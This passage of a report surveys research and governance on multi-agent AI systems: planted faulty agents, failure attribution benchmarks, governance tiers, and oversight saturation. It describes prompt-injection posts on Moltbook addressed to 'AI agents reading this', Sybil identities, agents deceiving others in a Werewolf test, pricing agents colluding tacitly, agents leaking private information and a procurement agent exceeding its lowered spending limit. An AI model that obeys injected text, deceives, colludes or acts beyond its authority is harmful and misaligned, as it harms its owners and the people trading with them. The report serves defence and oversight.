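Kim and colleagues used the browsing tasks to test whether a strong model paired with a weak one works better as the orchestrator or as the subagents. In all three model families, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse, by two to five percentage points. But the choice of orchestrator made a large difference in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so a builder would have to test both arrangements on the actual work.

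### What happens when one agent is faulty

The agents in the Google study were all trying to do the job, whereas Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately made one agent unreliable in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They tested six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text. In one method, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent would make subtle errors. In the other, software inserted errors into the agent's messages, by default in 20% of the lines or sentences.

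Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones (where the agents talk to each other as equals) and 23.7% in linear ones (where each agent passes its work to the next). The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. The size of the gap is less certain, because Huang and colleagues give different drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2%, in their conclusion.

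The hierarchical systems' better results may have come more from having two agents do the same work than from having one in charge. In one of these systems, two agents debate a question and a judge decides. The faulty agent was a debater, so the judge always had another answer to compare with the faulty one. In one of the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer.

The faulty agent in the main experiment was also always a worker. Programming scores fell further when Huang and colleagues instead sabotaged the agents that hand out tasks. In a linear system that simulates a software company, the score was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In a flat system with two agents, it was 29.3 when the assistant was faulty and 25.3 when the agent instructing it was faulty. So a hierarchy may cope well with a faulty worker but still be vulnerable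 when the agent handing out tasks is faulty.

Subtle errors were the most harmful. Agents usually noticed syntax errors, but they often missed code that ran and did the wrong thing. In all six systems, a false comment that a bug had been fixed could lead agents to accept code that still contained it. Obvious errors sometimes improved the results, because another agent asked for a correction and the rewrite also fixed existing mistakes. An overseer who tests a system with planted faults should therefore include some that are hard to spot.

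Huang and colleagues then tried telling every agent to challenge the work it received, and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a linear system of three programming agents, the score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when one agent had faulty instructions. It rose to 70.7 with the challenges, 74.4 with the inspector and 75.0 with both, which together recovered 96.4% of the loss. The challenges alone recovered 83% without a controller or any other additional agent, so they could be a starting point for anyone overseeing a system without an orchestrator.

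### A second route for the evidence

A reliable agent can still fail if it receives a damaged message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), using newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen on 100 tasks, including web administration, programming and office work. They dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages between agents, or replaced them with outdated ones. This time the flat design did best, succeeding in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the sequential design and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

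The agents in the flat design do not organise themselves, so its better result is not a win for self-organisation. The design has the same chain as the sequential one: a planner, a worker, a verifier and an agent that makes the final decision. It adds only a direct link that carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the final agent. The software makes this copy before it introduces the fault, so the copy arrives intact. In the hierarchical design, a supervisor sends a task to one worker and gets the evidence back by a single route.

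Almost all of the flat design's advantage came from faults in the message that the second link duplicates. Its success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the other two designs' when that message went missing, but the designs differed by less than one point when a fault affected an earlier message. A hierarchy with a second route for the evidence might have done just as well.

The scoring also contributed to the very low success rates. Some tasks required the expected evidence as well as the right answer. One run counted as a failure even though its final answer was correct, because the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. That standard is reasonable for a system that people need to audit, but a 97% failure rate under it doesn't mean that 97% of the answers were wrong.

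Lost information did less harm when an agent could get it again. In the web administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical designs in which a result from the website was lost. The agents later received another table of results in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed.

Silent failures are the most worrying for an overseer. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign. When part of a message was missing, the share rose to 76.2%, because the next agent could still read the rest and carried on. Messages that never arrived were much easier to notice.

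In the refund example, the identity agent could send its result to the payment program as well as to the orchestrator, and the program would pay only if the two copies matched. The copies would have to travel by separate routes. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault reached every route, and a second copy on the same message bus would be lost whenever the bus failed. Comparing copies also wouldn't help if the identity agent had accepted an impostor, since both would contain the same mistake.

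## Tracing a failure to its cause: the Who&When and MAST studies

Unless researchers planted the fault themselves, somebody has to work out from the record where a failure began. Two research projects from 2025 show how well people and language models can do this. MAST sorts failures by type, and Who&When tests whether a model can name the agent and the step that caused a failure.

### Fourteen types of failure

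MAST stands for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it by analysing 150 traces with expert annotators. Their dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular frameworks. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
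| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

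κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.88 means the human annotators agreed on 94% of the labels, if chance alone would have made them agree on half. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that the project uses a language model instead to label traces at scale.

As an example of one mode, suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a customer asks for a $240 refund on a coat bought 45 days ago.

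| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the policy agent whether the order qualifies |
| 2 | Policy | Misreads the date, notes that the order is 15 days old and approves $240 |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Asks a checking agent to verify the approval |
| 4 | Checking | Reads the policy agent's note instead of the order, and confirms the approval |
| 5 | Payment | Pays $240 |

Step 4 is an example of incorrect verification. The checking agent was meant to catch errors like the one at step 2, but it relied on the same wrong note.

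A failure mode in a trace isn't necessarily the cause of the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash. With that model, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones, while repeated steps appeared in 71% and 59%. If half of all runs failed, more than 80% of runs with incorrect verification would be failures, compared with about 55% of runs with repeated steps, which is close to the 50% rate for all runs. An overseer who counts failure modes therefore needs to count them in successful runs too.

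### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, wanted a single answer for each failed run: the responsible agent and the decisive step. They define a run τ as a sequence of actions in which exactly one agent acts at each step. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test a mistake that an agent made at step t, an annotator imagines a second run, τ′. Everything before step t stays the same, a correct action replaces the mistake, and the later actions change to follow correctly from it. The mistake is decisive if

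Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors, which are mistaken actions whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang and colleagues take the earliest one as the decisive step.

In the refund example, success means refusing the refund. Correcting the date at step 2 would have achieved that, and so would a proper check at step 4. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the policy agent is responsible because it made the earlier one. The definition suits a chain of assigned tasks like this one because the annotator can judge each agent's action against its defined job. However, like Barrak's scoring rule, it leaves out the failed check at step 4.

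The annotator first has to decide which actions were mistakes. At step 1, the orchestrator could have told the policy agent to read the date twice, which might also have saved the shop $240, but leaving out this advice wasn't a mistake. If the definition covered any action that could have gone better, annotators would blame the first agent in many runs.

The imagined second run also depends on the annotator's judgement. If the annotator imagines that every later action is correct, fixing even a harmless early mistake leads to success. An annotator could rerun the real agents instead, but Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *InconLens* that the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in another with identical inputs. One successful rerun after a correction is weak evidence that the correction made the difference if the uncorrected system would have succeeded 40% of the time from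 the same point.

### When no step is decisive

Suppose three agents set the terms for a $240 coat that cost the shop $160. The pricing agent takes $40 off, the loyalty agent gives the customer a $30 voucher, and the delivery agent waives a $20 courier fee. Each decision is within the agent's limits and would leave a profit on its own. Together they cost $90, so the shop loses $10 on every coat.

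If any one of these decisions had not been made, the shop would have made a profit. If an annotator counts all three as mistakes, the decisive step is by definition the earliest, whichever agent took it. If the agents acted independently in response to the same event, as they can on a message bus, their decisions may have no meaningful order. And if the annotator considers each decision reasonable, there is no mistake and so no decisive step. The underlying problem is that the shop has no rule limiting the total discount.

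An investigator could divide the responsibility instead. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes a method that uses the Shapley value, which averages the difference each agent makes over every order in which the agents could join. In the coat example, the loss appears only when the third concession is added. Each agent comes third in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility. This is fairer than blaming one agent, but it doesn't show that the shop should limit the total.

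Qi and colleagues report that most attribution methods assume a failure has a single cause. Some newer datasets allow for more than one. MP-Bench accepts several defensible answers for the same failure. According to *ASCon* (2026), a single run in Aegis-Bench can include several faulty agents.

### How the first methods scored

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent had built a team of agents specifically for each run's question, and these runs had at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. Its runs had up to 130 steps.

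Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers and discussed those cases until they agreed. At that rate, a company with 100 failures a day would need about 46 hours of expert time each day.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model do the work:

- *Whole log at once.* The model reads the entire log, then names an agent and a step.
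- *Step by step.* The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search.* The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

The table gives the accuracy with GPT-4o when it didn't know the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
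|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, probably because the model could see the consequences of each action. It was worse at finding the exact step in a long log. The step-by-step method narrowed the search but judged each action before seeing its consequences. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice. A log of 128 steps requires seven choices, so a model that makes each choice correctly 80% of the time finds the right step 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

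On the generated teams, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. The paper's headline scores, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, are averages that include tests where the model was given the correct answer to the task. The two scores also come from different methods.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One. Zhu and colleagues found that the orchestrator caused most failures in the browsing system they studied. These totals depend on the system and probably also on how annotators define fault.

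### The best results of 2026

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues reported the highest step accuracy yet on the generated teams in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their method, one agent turns the log into a graph. Each node covers one or more steps and can record their inputs, their outputs and who was responsible for them. An arrow connects two nodes if the later one reused something from the earlier one that contributed to the failure. Another agent starts at a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards, but moves the blame to an earlier node only if the original log supports this.

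The table compares this method with others that didn't have the correct answer.

| Method and model | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| A2P, GPT-4o | 65.4% | 47.5% | 58.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Influence graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 24.1% |
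| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the progress on the generated teams came from better models. The simple method of reading the whole log scored 13.5% with GPT-4o and 46.4% with Opus 5. The influence graph added nearly nine points. The resulting score beats the previous record of 51.6% by only about four runs, which could easily be due to chance.

On the longer Magentic-One logs, the best step accuracy hasn't improved since 2025, when A2P reached 29.3% with GPT-4o, so the best methods still miss the decisive step in about seven of ten runs. A2P has the model propose a cause, make a minimal correction and predict whether the run would then succeed. CHIEF named the right agent 72.4% of the time, but since its step accuracy was no higher than 29.3%, it must have chosen the wrong step in more than half of those cases. An overseer who acted on its answer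 might then correct a step that didn't cause the failure.

Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the right answer in 84% of the generated runs. That window covers up to seven steps, and the runs have at most ten, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can also inflate a score. If most decisive errors came at step 2, a program that always answered "step 2" would do well without reading anything. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

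A successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted an error into each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This tests cause more directly than an annotator's opinion does, although a single run could still have failed by chance after the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is already nearly solved for single-agent runs, and tests only runs with several agents. Because each run has one inserted error, the benchmark is a poor test of failures like the shop's loss on the coat, where no agent made a clear mistake.

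### Why attribution fails in different designs

The three reasons that Reid and colleagues give for failed attribution tend to arise in different designs.

Records are most likely to be incomplete in a hybrid, where agents can reach an agreement outside the controller's log, and on a message bus whose events lack parent identifiers. A trace is also incomplete if it leaves out what an agent read. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave this out by default, and the Who&When logs lack it too. The newer TraceElephant dataset includes the inputs and tool records for each step, and Qi and colleagues report that missing information can systematically bias attribution.

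The typical problem with orchestration is that the record is complete but hard to read. If every message passes through the controller, one long log may contain everything, but the decisive step is hard to find among a hundred ordinary ones. The way the record is presented matters too, although Reid and colleagues treat the problem as a matter of better record-keeping. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the text, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the generated teams rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved almost as much. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, so newer models may need less help with layout.

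Someone also has to notice that the run failed. Every run in Who&When is a known failure, but *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal. It also found that language models may give different detailed causes even when they judge the same output against the same correct answer. An operator can treat a model's diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it. Qi and colleagues describe a method, DoVer, that changes the suspected step, replays the run and compares the outcomes. The replay has to run in a sandbox if the agents can send money or email.

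Failures with no decisive step are most likely in choreography, especially when agents adapt to one another through shared state. Nobody has assigned the whole job, so there may be no standard for judging any one action wrong. Such failures can also occur under a controller if it approves several reasonable actions without considering their combined effect. Reid and colleagues conclude that investigators can attribute such a failure only to the participating agents as a group.

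### What the data leave out

These benchmarks provide little evidence about choreography. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that agents take turns, and the runs they collected from Magentic-One are orchestrated. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces come from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Three of MAST's failure modes (losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps) don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as agents never discovering that one of them has a useful ability.

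Who&When Pro covers a wider range of designs. *BLADE* (2026) uses its runs from Magentic-One, DyLAN (a debate system) and MetaGPT (which simulates a software company). For DyLAN, the labels give an agent and a round rather than an exact step. MetaGPT comes closest to choreography, because its agents read and write messages in a shared pool at different times. But *BLADE* classes it as a pipeline, in which work passes through a set sequence of roles. A pipeline is much easier to follow than a system where any event can trigger several agents at once.

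Nobody can therefore use these scores to predict how often an investigator would explain a failure in the security-alert pipeline or among Carlini's 16 compiler agents. Researchers could test this directly by removing a subscription in some runs and giving agents individually reasonable but conflicting rules in others. Investigators would then try to explain the failures from the logs, with and without parent identifiers. They could also use the list of subscriptions to rule out any agent that couldn't have received a particular event. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* notes that most diagnosis methods don't explicitly use this kind of information. The scoring would have to accept a combination of agents as an answer, because some correct explanations wouldn't name a single agent and step.

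## When no one owns all the agents: Australia's framework for multi-agent systems

Each failed run in Who&When came with a log that one research team could read in full. When agents belong to different companies, each company keeps its own log, and there may be no one with the right to read them all.

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute built their August 2026 framework around this problem. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The framework sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance any two interacting agents are certain to share.

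### Three tiers of control

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. An organisation moves between these tiers by changing where it deploys an agent, not by making the agent more capable. An "organisation" can also be a division or a team, so two departments of one company may need federated rules.

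An orchestrator needs authority over the agents it directs, and under singular governance the owner can grant that authority. Two companies will rarely let each other's orchestrators direct their agents. Instead, each company's agents can react to the other's messages, which is choreography, or both companies can join a platform that mediates between them. This matches Peltz's original use of "orchestration" and "choreography".

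A mediating platform has some of a controller's powers. It can reject a badly formed message, suspend a participant or cancel a deal. But it usually doesn't tell a participant's agent what to work on, so the arrangement is closer to a hybrid than to orchestration.

The available controls seem to depend partly on the agents' architecture, although according to the official summary of the framework by Reid and colleagues, they depend entirely on how much governance the agents share. A company that owns every agent on a message bus has the authority to stop a payment, but it still has to find the queued event that will trigger it.

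### One purchase in three tiers

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose procurement agent is negotiating to buy server hardware. The company authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, several days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit, say for $16,000. The company's options then depend on its relationship with the supplier.

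| | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The company's own equipment store | A seller in an online marketplace | A seller the agent found on the web |
| What the buyer can see | Both agents' instructions and logs | Its own agent's log, and any records the marketplace shares | Its own agent's log, including the messages it received |
| What the buyer can authorise | Both agents' actions | Its own agent's actions, within the marketplace's rules | Its own agent's actions only |
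| What the buyer can stop | Both agents and the transfer | Its own agent; the marketplace may be able to cancel the deal | Its own agent only |

If the supplier is the company's own equipment store, the mistake is easy to correct because the company can cancel the transfer without anyone else's consent. It can also stop both agents, as long as the stop command reaches any subagents they have started. To prevent a repeat, the software should check the spending limit at the start of the negotiation and again immediately before each purchase.

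In the original marketplace example, the supplier may already have set aside stock or shipped it. The buyer can no longer reverse the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could reduce this risk by making both agents confirm the terms in a structured message, then holding the deal for a cooling-off period. The confirmation would help if "delivery" meant the loading dock to one agent and the server room to the other. It wouldn't catch the wrong spending limit unless a person or program checked the price against the current limit at that point.

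Investigators need records from both companies. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared identity system and a tamper-evident log, in which each company cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature shows that the company committed to the record, but the record could still be false.

The companies also have opposing interests. If the buyer's agent explains that a budget cut prevents it from paying more than $10,000, the supplier's agent learns how much it can charge. Reid and colleagues cite research in which agents told to keep information private often revealed it by justifying their decisions.

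Some problems are visible only to the marketplace. Suppose three suppliers' agents set the price of the same server. Each learns that the others match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so all three settle on a high price without exchanging a message. To a buyer, the three similar quotes look normal. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but researchers have since produced similar behaviour with language models in simulations.

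A marketplace can look for matching price changes and suspend the agents involved. However, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more per sale when prices rise, so buyers may have reason to want a regulator to see the data too.

Purchases in which both the buyer and the seller use agents still seem to be uncommon. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with its suppliers, but as of August 2026 the suppliers were using human negotiators.

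On the open web, the buyer's agent may lack information about who owns the supplier's agent, whether it has permission to sell anything, or whether it is an agent at all. Once the buyer has paid, stopping its own agent has no effect on the other side. Reid and colleagues offer two responses. The buyer can restrict its agent, for example by letting it collect quotes but leaving the order to a person. Or the buyer can give its agent more freedom and have it look for counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards, an approach they call polycentric governance.

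Most of the infrastructure for the second approach is missing. Standards for digital credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents the way Let's Encrypt issues certificates to websites. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. If a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can halt it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying.

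Work on payments has progressed further. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment network can therefore provide shared rules for one part of a deal that is otherwise in the open tier.

### Agents that meet by accident

Reid and colleagues spoke to representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found in mid-2026 that these firms rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start their own subagents. Some customer-service systems passed a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent was active at a time and it received the whole conversation. The researchers spoke to selected firms and did not conduct a survey, so their findings can't show how common each arrangement is across the economy.

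The firms did have many separate agents, and Reid and colleagues note that these may meet through shared documents, calendars and code. Suppose a finance manager's AI assistant keeps the manager's mornings free, and a sales manager's AI assistant does the same for afternoons. The finance assistant moves their weekly budget meeting to 2 p.m. The sales assistant detects the change and moves it back to 10 a.m. The two agents are now in a reactive loop, even though neither has instructions about the other and neither manager has set up a multi-agent system.

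This is choreography that nobody planned. An ordinary inventory of AI systems would miss it, even if it correctly listed each assistant's owner, supplier, purpose and permissions, because it describes agents one at a time and the problem comes from a connection between two of them. A company with 200 agents has 19,900 pairs of agents that might affect each other.

A more useful inventory would also list shared resources, such as calendars, folders and code repositories, and record which agents can read each one and which can write to it. One agent can affect another if it can write to something the other reads. The entry for the managers' calendar would show that both assistants can read and write to it, so a loop is possible. If every agent can read and write everything, the inventory will link every agent to every other and be of little help, which is another reason to restrict permissions.

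Reid and colleagues list indirect links through a shared environment as a risk factor for federated systems, but such links can also form within one company, for example when agents use the same calendar.

A company's inventory may miss some agents. Suppliers are adding agents to office software, so staff can start using one without a new purchase. Customers bring agents too. A shop may have tested its refund agent only with people, and then a customer's personal agent starts making the requests. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can wrongly classify such a system as singular because it owns every agent it knows about. A separate access point for agents wouldn't solve this, since an undeclared agent can still use the one for people, and capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to keep them out.

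### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in early 2026, brought together agents with thousands of different owners. An OECD paper, as reported in PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, describes it as exclusively for agents, with people "welcome to observe". An agent that reads a post can decide for itself how to respond, so the network works like a very large shared state.

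In a risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts at prompt injection on Moltbook in 72 hours. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read. One account made 60 duplicate posts, which used formatting tags to address "AI agents reading this". These figures don't show how many attempts succeeded.

According to a separate disclosure, Moltbook let people edit any existing post without proving who they were. A post could therefore change after a company had checked it but before the company's agent read it. It could also change after the agent read it, so an investigator might not find the original text on the site. The agent's own log needs to include a copy of the text it read.

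Security researchers could trace the network's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities. The ratio doesn't prove deception, since one person can have good reasons to run many agents, but it does make agreement among agents on such a network weak evidence. If the procurement agent asked there about a server supplier, a supplier with 88 agents could have all of them recommend it.

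This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many parties. The remedy is to link every agent to a verified owner and count owners instead of agents. This requires identity infrastructure that open environments lack.

An agent's own judgement is a poor substitute. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, some agents had to deceive the others about whose side they were on. According to Reid and colleagues, the deceivers won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

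Moltbook had some governance because it had an operator, and Reid and colleagues use it as an example in their chapters on both federated and open environments. But an operator can act only on its own platform. An agent that picks up a malicious instruction there may carry it back to its owner's company and pass it on to other agents. The company might notice only a strange request from one of its internal agents, with no sign that a post on a social network caused it.

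To limit this, a company can have one agent read outside posts and paraphrase them for the agents that do the work. If the reading agent has no permission to act, a hidden command can't make it spend money or send files. The paraphrase may also remove the command, but it could still contain a false claim about a supplier.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Many of these controls end with a person approving something. Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more decisions than people can properly review. Reid and colleagues describe how this weakens review over time. Reviewers come to trust the system's output and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

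Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check a refund and can work carefully for five hours a day. That reviewer can check 100 refunds a day. If ten agents each submit 30 refunds a day, the shop needs three reviewers. With only one, each refund gets a minute of attention, but the shop's records will still show that a person approved every payment.

The reviewer's accuracy may not reveal the problem. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, someone who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch. They also suggest tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they overrule the agent or refer a case to someone else.

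Their main proposal is to cap each reviewer's load, with separate limits for different risk levels. If requests exceed the limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They don't suggest a number, and the right one will differ between jobs. A shop could find its own limit by planting bad refunds at different workloads. If reviewers catch nine out of ten at 100 refunds a day and only five out of ten at 200, the limit should be well below 200.

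Such a limit is easiest to enforce when one organisation can slow all the agents. In a marketplace, the supplier may sell the servers to someone else while the buyer's reviewer works through a queue, which puts pressure on the reviewer to hurry. A cooling-off period that applies to everyone removes some of that pressure, but in an open environment nobody has to observe one.

A company can also reduce the number of decisions that need a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos did this with its internal IT requests. An agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%,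 which include security changes.

This leaves engineers with about four in ten requests. The savings depend on putting each request in the right group. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful because withdrawing someone's access doesn't recover data they have already copied.

Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people even when an agent could make them, so that reviewers keep their skills. If a company automates all the easy cases, new staff may have no way to learn how to judge the hard ones.

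### What other governments ask for

Other official guidance from 2026 deals with several agents working together. Most of it doesn't require an orchestrator, but it tends to assume that one organisation has authority over the agents.

IMDA describes three arrangements: agents that work in sequence, a supervisor that directs specialists, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Only the second has a controlling agent. IMDA says no arrangement is right for every task. It asks organisations to limit each agent's tools and permissions, assign responsibility among staff and outside suppliers, test agents before deployment and monitor them afterwards. Where possible, it wants software to enforce human approval, rather than relying on a rule in the agent's prompt.

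These steps assume an owner who can carry them out. IMDA warns about "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. It also gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. If both agents belong to one shop, a manager can decide which rule takes priority, but if one belongs to a marketplace and the other to a seller, the two companies need an agreement. IMDA recognises that testing becomes harder across organisations, especially when one company can't inspect another's system.

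For OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything. This limits the damage any one agent can do but creates more handoffs to oversee.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) are more cautious. The Canadian edition of their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) also calls for gradual deployment, strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring and strong identity management.

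The agencies write that a person typically designs and configures the system, although some agents can start subagents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agencies' list of risks includes flawed orchestration parameters. Both points fit a system that somebody set up as a whole, but the two calendar assistants have no orchestration parameters, and each would probably be rated low-risk if the company assessed it separately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre does warn that unexpected behaviour in one component can affect an entire system.

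The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) summarises interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. It describes what organisations do and doesn't set requirements. None of the organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let agents work alone up to a predefined checkpoint, where a person has to review or approve the work before it continues.

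Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama define agentic AI as generally involving "multiple co-ordinated AI agents", which leaves out agents that meet by accident. They also give coordinated agents more prominence than the Australian consultations do. The difference may be partly because the OECD interviews included leading AI developers, who are probably more likely to connect agents on purpose.

A checkpoint doesn't need an orchestrator, but somebody has to know where in the workflow to put it. Agents that interact by accident have no common workflow, so the check has to go on whatever they share. For example, the calendar software could block a third move of the budget meeting in one day until one of the managers approves it.
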